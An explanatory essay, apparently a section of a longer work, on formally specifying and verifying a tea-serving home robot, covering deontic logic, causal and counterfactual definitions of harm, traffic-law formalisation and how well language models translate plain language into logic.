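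An engineer who checks the first three lines for consistency before any tea has spilled will find no contradiction. But adding "Spill" produces one, so those three lines entail ¬Spill. A prover given only rules about what the robot ought to do can therefore conclude that it never spills tea.

One well-known repair ranks the worlds from best to worst. O(Alarm | Spill) then means that the robot sounds the alarm in the best of the worlds where it has spilled tea. The best worlds overall can still have no alarm. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) instead turns obligations into constraints that apply only under certain conditions, which also resolves Chisholm's puzzle. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), an agent that breaks a policy incurs a penalty, so it can still compare the courses of action that remain. The puzzle is no longer a serious obstacle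 for people who know about it, but *PolicyKG* still adopts the standard axioms.

Obligations also change over time. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) extends Reiter's successor-state axioms to obligations, so that a description can include what an action obliges somebody to do. For example, accepting an order for tea could oblige the robot to deliver it, unless somebody cancels the order first.

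### CODORD: from written rules to logic

Writing such rules by hand requires trained logicians. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme to automate much of the work, with a planned start in February 2025. Under its call for proposals, *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, software should generate 40 per cent of the finished logical sentences after one year and 80 per cent after two, compared with none at the time of the call. People may revise the output, and a reasoner using it should eventually give answers at least as accurate as those it derives from hand-written rules.

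The programme's web page, DARPA's *Disruption Opportunity*, lists six papers from three teams but no scores against these targets. The papers report mixed results. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 6,232 tasks about taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. On the 35 hardest tax calculations, the best score was 44.4 per cent with Prolog and 41.2 per cent with direct answers, a difference well within the margin of error.

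Many of the wrong programs ran without any error message. Dou and colleagues examined hard cases that three of the models never got right. In housing law, over 90 per cent of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common mistake was getting the facts of the case wrong. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, raised one model's score on hard tax calculations from 30 to 60 per cent by letting it search the statute as a file. But the model didn't translate the statute into logic, so this approach produces no axioms that a verifier could use.

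A third paper, *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has a language model write default rules and exceptions for ErgoAI, a logic programming system. It reports an overall improvement of 11.84 per cent over other ways of using language models. However, the method discards any part of the program that doesn't compile, and Nananukul and colleagues acknowledge that this could remove important information. For example, a rule about where a cup may stand could lose its exception for toddlers.

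### Traffic rules

Traffic law is closer to the tea robot's problem, because it governs how things move near people. Engineers often formalise it in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("at some point from now on"), with time limits if needed. For example,

G (Spill → F[0,2] Alarm)

reads "whenever the robot spills tea, it sounds the alarm within two seconds".

In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich formalised nine rules for German motorways, including rules about stopping, reversing and leaving a path for emergency vehicles. They based the formulas on the German road traffic regulation, an international convention and court decisions, and tested them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. The regulation has over fifty sections, so the nine rules cover only a small part of it. The group later added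 rules for intersections.

They had to replace vague words with calculations. "Safe distance" became a formula based on both vehicles' speeds, reaction time and braking. If another car cuts in, the driver behind has a few seconds to restore the distance. Braking counts as unnecessary if it is harder than a fixed threshold and isn't a response to the vehicle in front. A computer can check these conditions at every moment of a recording, but a driver who brakes hard for a deer breaks the rule unless the formula includes an exception for deer.

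Other parts of the regulation are harder to formalise. Drivers must behave around children so that endangering them is ruled out, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Taken literally, "ruled out" would stop traffic near a school, but a looser reading needs a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which the law doesn't give.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this kind of difficulty in 1958. His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but perhaps not to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a general word has a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. Lon Fuller replied that even the core can be doubtful, because it is unclear whether the rule would forbid veterans from putting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

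Hart later used the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term "open texture". It means that however carefully one defines a word, an unforeseen case may turn up that the definition doesn't settle.

An engineer can reply that a specification doesn't have to capture a word's ordinary meaning. It can set a stricter, artificial boundary that includes all the doubtful cases. Hobbs and Gordon note that there is no exact minimum height for being tall. There is also no exact temperature at which tea becomes hot, but the specification can require that no liquid above 44 °C touches anyone's skin. In experiments from the 1940s, skin took about six hours to burn at that temperature, so every ordinary tea scald violates the requirement, and nobody has to decide how red skin must be to count as burned.

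This works well when a word depends on a measurable quantity and being too strict causes only inconvenience. It works less well for "unnecessary braking", where a stricter limit may prevent some rear-end collisions but cause others. It also doesn't remove open texture. For example, the requirement about liquids doesn't cover steam, or a metal spoon that has been standing in the tea.

The requirement may also prevent the robot from doing its job. Many people drink tea at about 60 °C, so a robot that serves it to a willing adult violates the requirement when the adult takes a sip. The engineer could add an exception for people who drink on purpose. But a toddler who grabs the cup and drinks from it also does so on purpose, so the exception has to mention what the person understands about hot tea, which brings back the problem of describing beliefs.

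Another option is to leave the word vague and let a language model judge each case. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a study that compared chatbots with people on the legal standard of reasonableness. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. Even if a model judged very well, the verifier would still have to prove something about its answers.

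### Predicting the child or allowing any movement

Suppose the child is building a tower of blocks in the middle of a living room five metres square. A description of the child's mind might include the goal of finishing the tower and a default rule that children keep pursuing their goals. Together these imply that the child stays put, so the robot can carry an open cup along the wall. But the child may leave the tower if the doorbell rings, and the proof doesn't cover trips on which the prediction is wrong.

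The alternative is to let the child in the model run in any direction at up to, say, 5 metres per second, which is faster than a small child can run. The robot drives at half a metre per second and brakes at no more than 1.2 m/s², the earlier limit for a sudden stop. It needs perhaps 0.2 seconds to react and about 0.4 seconds to stop, during which the child can cover 3.1 metres and the robot moves 0.2 metres. So the robot has to start reacting while the child is still 3.3 metres away. The corners of the room are only about 3.5 metres from the middle, so a robot in the middle would have to stop for a child almost anywhere in the room.

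Stopping doesn't solve the problem either, because the child can still run into a stationary robot. If the child may go anywhere, no proof can show that an open cup within reach is safe. The failed proof is useful because it shows the engineer that the task must change, whether by using a closed flask, putting up a gate, or waiting until the child has left the room.

The two approaches can be combined. The robot can use predictions to decide when to set off and which route to take, while the proof relies only on the limit on speed. A wrong prediction then makes the tea late but doesn't invalidate the proof. Theories like Gordon and Hobbs's are best used for these predictions, which only have to be usually right.

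Even the speed limit needs care, because it applies only to the child's body. A thrown wooden block can travel faster than 5 metres per second and knock over a cup that the child never comes near.

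## Defining cause and harm

Suppose the child throws a block, the block knocks the cup out of the robot's gripper, and the tea scalds the child. It is unclear whether this violates the requirement "the robot never scalds anyone", because the robot was carrying the cup but the child threw the block. To decide, a verifier needs a formal definition of when one event causes another. For requirements that mention harm in general, it also needs a definition of harm.

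### Equations with a direction

Most of the definitions in use rely on structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations. Take three variables that are 1 for yes and 0 for no: Brake (the robot brakes hard), Bump (the child bumps the robot's arm) and Scald (tea scalds the child). If the cup is so full that either event tips tea over the child, the equation is

Scald = Brake ∨ Bump

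Circumstances outside the model, known as the context, determine whether the robot brakes and whether the child bumps it.

The equation has a direction, because the right side determines the left. This matters when somebody intervenes, which in a causal model means replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value. Putting a lid on the cup replaces the equation with Scald = 0 and leaves the values of Brake and Bump unchanged. In ordinary logic, "no scald" and the old formula would together entail that nobody braked or bumped anything. The earlier law about lids and upside-down cups lacked this direction.

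The simplest test for a cause, which comes from the law, is that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. In the model, one sets A to 0 and checks whether B changes. If the robot brakes hard and nobody bumps it, setting Brake to 0 changes Scald to 0, so the braking caused the scald.

The test fails if the robot brakes hard and a child bumps it at the same time. Setting only one of Brake and Bump to 0 leaves Scald at 1, because the other event is enough to cause the scald. By this test, neither event caused it. A robot that brakes hard every time a child bumps it would therefore satisfy a requirement never to cause a scald.

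### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a better definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In this version, X = x (one event or several together) is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, and another value x′ such that φ does not happen if one changes X to x′ while holding W at its actual values.
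- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

With W empty, AC2 is the simple test. In the case of the braking and the bump, setting Brake to 0 while holding Bump at its actual value of 1 leaves Scald at 1, so the braking is not a cause by itself. But the pair "Brake = 1 and Bump = 1" is a cause, because setting both to 0 makes Scald 0 and changing only one of them doesn't. Halpern calls each event in such a pair "part of a cause", and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. (The 2001 and 2005 versions allow setting Bump to 0 even though the bump happened, which makes the braking a cause by itself.) An engineer who uses the 2015 version should therefore require that nothing the robot does is part of a cause of a scald.

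Holding facts fixed helps when one cause gets in ahead of another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Similarly, the robot might brake and empty the cup over the child a moment before the child's arm hits the cup. Two more variables record how the tea came out:

ByBrake = Brake
ByBump = Bump ∧ ¬ByBrake
Scald = ByBrake ∨ ByBump

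The actual value of ByBump is 0, because the cup was already empty when the arm hit it. If we hold ByBump at 0 and set Brake to 0, Scald becomes 0, so the braking is a cause. No such change works for the bump, so it is not a cause or part of one.

Engineers may not need to write separate equations to use the definition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises it to other frameworks that can evaluate "what if" statements, and *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) defines causes directly in the situation calculus, in which the robot's successor-state axioms are already written. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies all three versions of the definition to fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to record how component failures combine to make a system fail.

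### Adding what is normal

Some of the definition's results are disputed. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of the survival under the definition. Many people find this unreasonable, since the antidote only averted a danger it had brought about.

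The usual repair adds information about what is normal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) combines an earlier version of the definition with a theory of defaults. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2013) ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, and allows some pairs to be incomparable. A change then counts for AC2 only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. In the world without the antidote, the assassin poisons the coffee anyway, contrary to the plan. That world is less normal than the actual one, so the antidote is no longer a cause.

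This repair can also miss harm that a robot causes. If "normal" means "usual" and the robot always brakes hard, a world in which it brakes gently is less normal than the actual one, so the hard braking doesn't count as a cause of the scald. To prevent this, the engineer has to define normal driving as the way the robot ought to drive.

Philosophers are still proposing and rejecting definitions of cause. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) argues that comparing seven accounts by the philosophers Andreas and Günther with each other undermines all of them. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

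### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Half of those it kills would have recovered without treatment.

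| | Survive | Survive, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Doctors prefer treatment 1, but a program that looks only at survival rates can't tell the two apart. Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, in this case no treatment:

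harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U is the utility of an outcome, a number for how good the outcome is for the person. The "max" leaves out everyone who did at least as well as they would have under the default action. If survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit. The overall gain is benefit minus harm, which is 0.3 for both treatments.

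To make a program avoid harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximise utility minus harm, with the harm multiplied by a chosen weight. They tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found a dose with 90 per cent less expected harm than the most effective dose and only 2 per cent less effect.

Penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily is not a reliable alternative. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment, even if the program can learn again there.

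*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to programs that make one decision after another. Its "harm rate" is the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than a given alternative. This rate can be high even for an action that is better on average, if its effects vary widely between people.

### What a trial can't measure

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so a trial would show only that half of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive. The share of all patients whom the treatment kills but who would have lived without it could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent, however many patients the trial enrols.

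*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies how far extra assumptions can narrow such ranges. In its models, an outcome may still depend on chance even when every hidden factor is fixed. Allowing for this chance doesn't change the ranges by itself, but it permits new assumptions that can narrow them, such as that no hidden factor ever makes an outcome certain.

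If outcomes depend only on chance, with no hidden factors, a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent. The harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments. The harm of zero for treatment 1 therefore comes from the description of how it works, not from survival rates. Without such a description, a safety proof has to assume the worst case, which here is the full death rate of 20 per cent.

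### Harm as falling below a default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms a person if

- H1: the outcome is worse for the person than the default utility, and
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has the Halpern-Pearl meaning, which lets one hold other facts fixed when testing for causation. "Strict harm" adds a third condition, H3, that the alternative would not in fact have led to an even worse outcome.

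H1 separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he had no reason to expect them, so Batman hasn't harmed him. Not tipping a waiter has the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues think it harms waiters in the United States, where tips are a large part of their income, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

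H3 matters in the example of a self-driving car that approaches a stationary car. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though his injuries would have been worse if it had done nothing. The car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob objects that he could have swerved around the stationary car if he had been alerted. If the model includes "alert the driver" as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the self-driving car strictly harmed him.

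The two definitions give different results in several cases. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that in this case it should be no treatment.

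Richens and colleagues answer with their own example, in which a soldier is drowning within range of two enemy snipers. If his officer attempts a rescue, the first sniper will shoot the soldier, and if not, the second will. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. By Richens and colleagues' definition, the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died anyway. But under H2 we can hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think this answer is plainly wrong, and that seems right.

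They also object to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, because it measures harm against the best available alternative. By that measure even treatment 1 does harm, since 16 per cent of patients in Richens and colleagues' model die with it but would have survived with treatment 2. The corresponding figure for treatment 2 is also 16 per cent, so the measure doesn't distinguish the treatments.

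Computing time is another point of dispute. To check H2, a program may have to try every set of facts to hold fixed, and 50 yes-or-no variables have about a thousand trillion such sets. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small enough to check. Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses, which no program can try one by one.

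### A robot that fails to warn

Current plans for safety proofs already include such comparisons. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, gives an example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

Suppose a parent leaves hot tea on a low table and the child reaches for it. The robot is standing nearby and detects this, but its loudspeaker stays silent. If a warning would have stopped the child, the equation is

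Scald = Reach ∧ ¬Warn

By the Halpern-Pearl definition the silence is a cause of the scald, because a missing action can be a cause like any other. Whether it is also a harm depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What the robot should be compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Silence | No harm |
| Usual behaviour | A warning, if the robot usually gives one | Harm |
| Default outcome | An unhurt child | Harm |

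If harm is measured against what would have happened had the robot done nothing, a robot that stands by during every accident in the house does zero harm. This definition may be acceptable for a robot that only carries tea, but not for one that parents bought to watch their child.

The baseline also needs a starting time. If the robot put the cup on the low table five minutes before the child reaches for it, a comparison that starts when the child reaches still counts the robot's silence as harmless. Starting the comparison at the beginning of each job catches this case, because the cup would still be in the kitchen if the robot had done nothing since then, but it misses the case in which a parent put the tea there. "Doing nothing" also needs a definite meaning for a robot that is already moving, since cutting the power to its wheels might spill the tea.

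The robot's usual behaviour is a better baseline where people have come to rely on it. If the robot has warned the child every day for a year, the parents may have stopped watching so closely. But a robot that has never warned anyone does no harm by staying silent under this standard either. Richens and colleagues make the baseline depend on duty, so a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient, while a passing stranger who does the same only fails to help.

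A default outcome of "nobody gets hurt" is the strictest of the three. Every scald the robot could have prevented then counts against it, even from cups it never touched. A proof would have to cover every hot drink in the house, and the robot might have to follow the child around all day.

The phrase in the ARIA thesis also has two possible readings. It could limit how much the robot raises the probability of a scald, or the probability of a scald that would not otherwise have happened. These quantities differ for Treatment 2, which lowers the death rate by 30 percentage points but kills 10 per cent of all patients, who would have lived untreated. Ammann mentions the example together with "counterfactual queries", which suggests the second reading. Neither quantity can exceed the plain probability of a scald, so an engineer who can prove a low enough limit on that probability doesn't have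 to choose between the readings.

### Baselines that move

Comparing each new option with current practice can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and number six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
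| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for a sixth |

Suppose at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

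Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which can't produce a circular ranking. In their example, every option averages 3.5 if the outcome numbers serve as utilities. But average utility also fails to distinguish between the two treatments that Richens and colleagues describe. A less drastic solution is to keep the baseline fixed. The formula of Richens and colleagues then gives each option a single number, so the ranking can't be circular.

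Similarly, if the manufacturer compares each version of the robot's software only with the one before, a series of approved updates can leave most families worse off than they were with the original.

### Who writes the model

All these definitions need a causal model, and Halpern shows how much depends on the choice of variables. In the case where the robot brakes just as the child bumps it, somebody could add a variable for braking without a bump:

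OnlyBrake = Brake ∧ ¬Bump
Scald = Bump ∨ OnlyBrake

The tea scalds the child in exactly the same cases as before. But OnlyBrake is actually 0, and if we hold it there and set Bump to 0, Scald becomes 0. The bump is now a cause by itself, so by AC3 the braking isn't part of a cause. Halpern considers this a strength, because the variables express what the modeller cares about. But in a safety proof it is a loophole. A manufacturer could clear its robot by rewriting the equations, and no test that varies only the braking and the bumping would distinguish the two models.

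Beckers and colleagues don't expect there to be a single correct model. In one of their examples, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. Whether the rescuer harmed her depends on whether the model includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact, and on which outcome is the default. Richens and colleagues assume for most of their results that the causal model is known.

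*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of an AI system's decision, relative to a baseline decision, using the system's own internal model of the world. If that model doesn't include toddlers climbing on chairs, the expected harm of leaving tea on a high shelf is zero.

An engineer can test some of the equations by filling the cup with cold water, making the robot brake and measuring where the water lands. A critic can inspect the list of options and point out that "warn the child" is missing. But no experiment can determine the baseline, because it depends on what the family is entitled to expect from the robot.

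## Translating plain language into logic with language models

Cyc's staff spent roughly ten minutes on each axiom, whereas a language model can draft one in seconds. Language models have also learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text. If you ask a current model how hot tea might reach a toddler, its answer will include low tables and tablecloths, even though nobody entered a rule about them. People may no longer need to write world descriptions by hand.

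Autoformalization is the automatic translation of plain language into a formal language. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues divide it into two tasks. The first, ontology extraction, is choosing the symbols, their meanings, and any background axioms. The second, logical translation, is writing a sentence as a formula with those symbols. Almost all published methods do both in one step, which makes it hard to tell where a model went wrong.

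### One sentence, several formulas

The survey's example from earlier, "Every student passed some exam", has at least three reasonable translations:

∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

Suppose we now learn that logic was the only exam. The formula with Passed then entails that every student passed logic, and the one with Grade entails that every student got a sufficient grade in logic. Nothing new follows from the formula with PassedSomeExam. Brunello and colleagues see no reason in principle to prefer one set of symbols over another until we know what else the description has to cover.

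Fixing the symbols doesn't settle the translation either. With Student, Exam and Passed, the sentence could also mean that there is one particular exam that everybody passed:

∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

Now suppose parents tell the tea robot to "keep hot drinks away from children". Three engineers might write:

- Distance: ∀d ∀p ∀t (HotDrink(d, t) ∧ Child(p) → distance(d, p, t) > 1)
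- Reach: ∀d ∀p ∀t (HotDrink(d, t) ∧ Child(p) → ¬CanReach(p, d, t))
- Placing: ∀d ∀p ∀t (HotDrink(d, t) ∧ Child(p) → ¬PutsWithinReach(robot, d, p, t))

In words, a hot drink is always more than a metre from any child, no child can ever reach a hot drink, or the robot never puts a hot drink within a child's reach. The formulas give different verdicts on ordinary situations:

| Situation | Distance | Reach | Placing |
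|---|---|---|---|
| The robot puts tea on a shelf 80 cm above the child's head | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| A parent puts tea on the low table beside the child | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| The robot puts tea at the far end of a two-metre table, and the tablecloth hangs down beside the child | Satisfied | Depends on "CanReach" | Depends on "PutsWithinReach" |

None of the engineers has made a logical mistake. "Placing" requires the least of the robot, so it is probably the easiest to prove, but parents who hear about the proof may think it guarantees "Reach". The parents' instruction also leaves out the facts about pulling tablecloths and climbing on chairs, so somebody still has to write axioms for them.

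Small words such as "if" and "the" can also be ambiguous. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used collections of sentences and formulas and listed recurring ambiguities. For example, "Children may have tea if it is cool" can mean that cool tea is allowed, or that only cool tea is. In unclear cases the auditors chose the weaker reading, under which nothing forbids giving a child boiling tea. Without further context, they also translate "the cube is red" as "there is a red cube". Translated the same way, "the child is out of the room" is true when only one of two children has left. These conventions are fine for a dataset, but a safety engineer would usually want the stricter reading, and would first have to notice the ambiguity.

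### How researchers score translations

To score a translation automatically, one normally needs a correct formula to compare it with. Such formulas are expensive because whoever writes them has to know logic. Software therefore wrote most of the formulas in the larger datasets that Brunello and colleagues list:

| Dataset | Sentences with formulas | Who or what wrote the formulas |
|---|---|---|
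| Text2log | about 100,000 | Grammar rules |
| MALLS | about 28,000 | GPT-4 |
| ProverQA | about 17,000 | A rule-based generator |
| Willow | about 16,000 | GPT-4, mostly |
| ProofFOL | about 10,000 | GPT-4o |
| FOLIO | about 3,800 | Experts |
| Grade Grinder | about 280 | Students, with automatic marking |

A solver can check whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the stored one if both use the same symbols. Looser measures can be misleading. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) criticise a score used by the MALLS team, which compares truth tables and ignores "every" and "some". A model that turns "every" into "some" in a rule about hot cups would lose no marks on it. The guidelines for the people who checked MALLS had a similar fault, since they allowed "there is a turtle that has a shell and can swim" as a translation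 of "a turtle has a shell and can swim".

A popular shortcut does without stored formulas. The model translates some premises and a conclusion, and a prover then works out whether the conclusion follows, its opposite follows, or neither. If the verdict is the expected one, the translation counts as correct. But wrong formulas can produce the right verdict. Take the rule that every hot cup can burn someone, and suppose the model writes ∧ where → should be:

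∀x (Cup(x) ∧ Hot(x) ∧ CanBurn(x))

This means that everything in the world, including the child, is a hot cup that can burn someone. It still entails that cup c1 can burn someone, so the model passes. A model can also pass when its premises don't connect. If it writes Hot in one premise and HighTemperature in another, the prover may derive nothing, and the model then passes whenever the expected answer is "neither".

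Comparing a solver's verdict with the expected one can miss many wrong formulas. In FOLIO, the auditors found wrong formulas in 42.5 per cent of the 275 entries they checked, but a solver working from the original formulas disagreed with the expected verdict only 18 per cent of the time.

### Scores

When Brunello, Geatti and colleagues supplied the symbols, OpenAI's o3-mini translated 94 per cent of the Grade Grinder sentences correctly and 80 per cent of those from FOLIO. The true figure for FOLIO is higher. The researchers looked at 302 sentences that both o3-mini and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had apparently got wrong every time, and found that the dataset's own formula was wrong for 93 of them.

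The later audit corrected such errors in part of FOLIO and in 100 sentences from MALLS, where 42 per cent of the formulas were wrong. One of them was meant to express that a vacation is relaxing if it has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but it meant that every relaxing vacation has both. With the corrected formulas, the score of Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from 51 to 74 per cent on FOLIO and from 66 to 86 per cent on MALLS. Without the ambiguous sentences, it scored 83 and 94 per cent. Gemma 4 31B is fairly small, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

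The FOLIO score is also lower because about a quarter of the entries are stories of around six sentences, and one mistranslated sentence makes the whole story count as wrong. A world model has the same problem on a larger scale, since even if each axiom had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, a description with 200 axioms would contain about two wrong ones.

### Good grammar, wrong meaning

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing what AI agents may do. In several of them, models wrote grammatically correct temporal logic formulas more than 90 per cent of the time. Getting the meaning right was much harder. On Planetarium, a benchmark that asks for formal descriptions of planning problems, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were grammatical but only 24.8 per cent were correct. The best model with extra training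 for the task got 34.2 per cent correct.

Those two low figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from a single benchmark and from models of GPT-4o's generation, and Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty at the lowest of four levels. But more recent work has found the same kind of gap. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate mathematical statements into the language of the proof assistant Lean. The best system was an agent that works in several steps. Lean accepted 198 of its 227 statements as well formed, but only 131 of those had the right meaning, so about a third of the accepted statements were wrong.

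That agent captured the intended meaning far more often than any of the systems that answered in a single attempt, which got at most 27 per cent right. It also had the widest gap between the share of formulas that Lean accepted and the share that were correct. As tools get better at making formulas compile, an engineer therefore has weaker evidence that a formula is correct when it compiles.

### When the model chooses the symbols

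Far less is known about how well models choose the symbols. Brunello and colleagues found no study that directly evaluates this choice, and hardly any methods designed to make it well. Researchers normally assume that if the formula is right, the symbols must have been adequate.

GPT-4 chose the symbols in MALLS as well as writing the formulas, and the auditors often found predicates such as WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents, which pack half a sentence into one symbol. If a model translated the parents' instruction in the same way, as ¬LeavesHotDrinkNearChild(robot), a verifier couldn't connect the formula to cups, tables or distances.

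A more careful approach combines people and models. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. For each body of law, they sketched a vocabulary by hand, had a language model extend it, and then corrected the result according to a list of design principles. They report close to 200 predicates. Some rules still needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, and the model substituted whichever predicate seemed closest, sometimes a different one on a second attempt. For the tea robot, a model without a predicate for "pulls" might use "touches" instead, and the description would leave out the tablecloth.

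### Cheap proofs

In 2026, finding proofs has become much easier, and AI systems have solved many long-open mathematical problems. When Lean accepts a proof, people can be confident that the formal statement follows, but less confident that it is the statement they had in mind. As proofs become easier to find, more of the remaining risk therefore comes from formal statements that don't match what people meant.

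*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set (for example, all the numbers from 0 to 1) attains a maximum. The core of a correct translation is that some point x is at least as high as every point y:

∃x ∀y f(y) ≤ f(x)

A translation can go wrong by leaving out the condition that the set is not empty. The result is false, so attempts to prove it will fail and somebody may look for the reason. Swapping the quantifiers is more treacherous:

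∀y ∃x f(y) ≤ f(x)

This means that for every point there is one at least as high. That is true of any function, because x and y can be the same point, so a prover will succeed immediately. A similar swap turns "there is a shelf that no child can reach" into "for every child there is a shelf that this child can't reach". If the toddler can't reach the top shelf and the ten-year-old can't squeeze through to the one behind the sofa, only the second statement is true, and the robot has no shelf where the tea would be out of both children's reach.

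Mistranslated axioms are more dangerous than mistranslated theorems. A false theorem usually fails because the prover has to prove it, but the prover uses axioms without testing them. Suppose a model translates "tea in a level cup doesn't spill if the cup is standing still" and drops the condition. The prover can then prove that tea in a level cup won't spill, however hard a robot carrying it brakes. A stronger prover makes this worse because it finds more false conclusions.

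Hidden conventions can have the same effect. One of the errors in *Beyond Compilation* involved a group of matrices, all of which must have inverses. Lean's mathematical library assigns every matrix an inverse, using zero when none exists, and the translated statement didn't exclude matrices without a true inverse. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore met every condition of the theorem but not its conclusion. A kitchen description could have a similar problem if the software records a temperature of zero when it has no reading, because any cup it hasn't measured would then count as cold.

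### Nothing to compare the formula with

There is a good case that models will soon write adequate descriptions of a home. *LeanSide* (2026) checks students' mathematical proofs by translating each step into Lean, and experts judged the translation unfaithful for only 18 of 1,038 correct steps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. GPT-4 wrote better conditions than GPT-3.5, which suggests that this skill improves as models do. People aren't a high standard to beat either, as the formulas that experts wrote for FOLIO show.

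The main objection is that there is no independent reference to check the translation against. Programmers can test a program against its specification, but as Lahiri points out, only the user can say whether the specification itself is right. For the tea robot, the requirement has to match what the parents want and the axioms have to match the home. A solver can't check either match, because neither the parents' wishes nor the home exists as a formula to compare with the model's draft. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but without a reference it is hard to tell how many remain.

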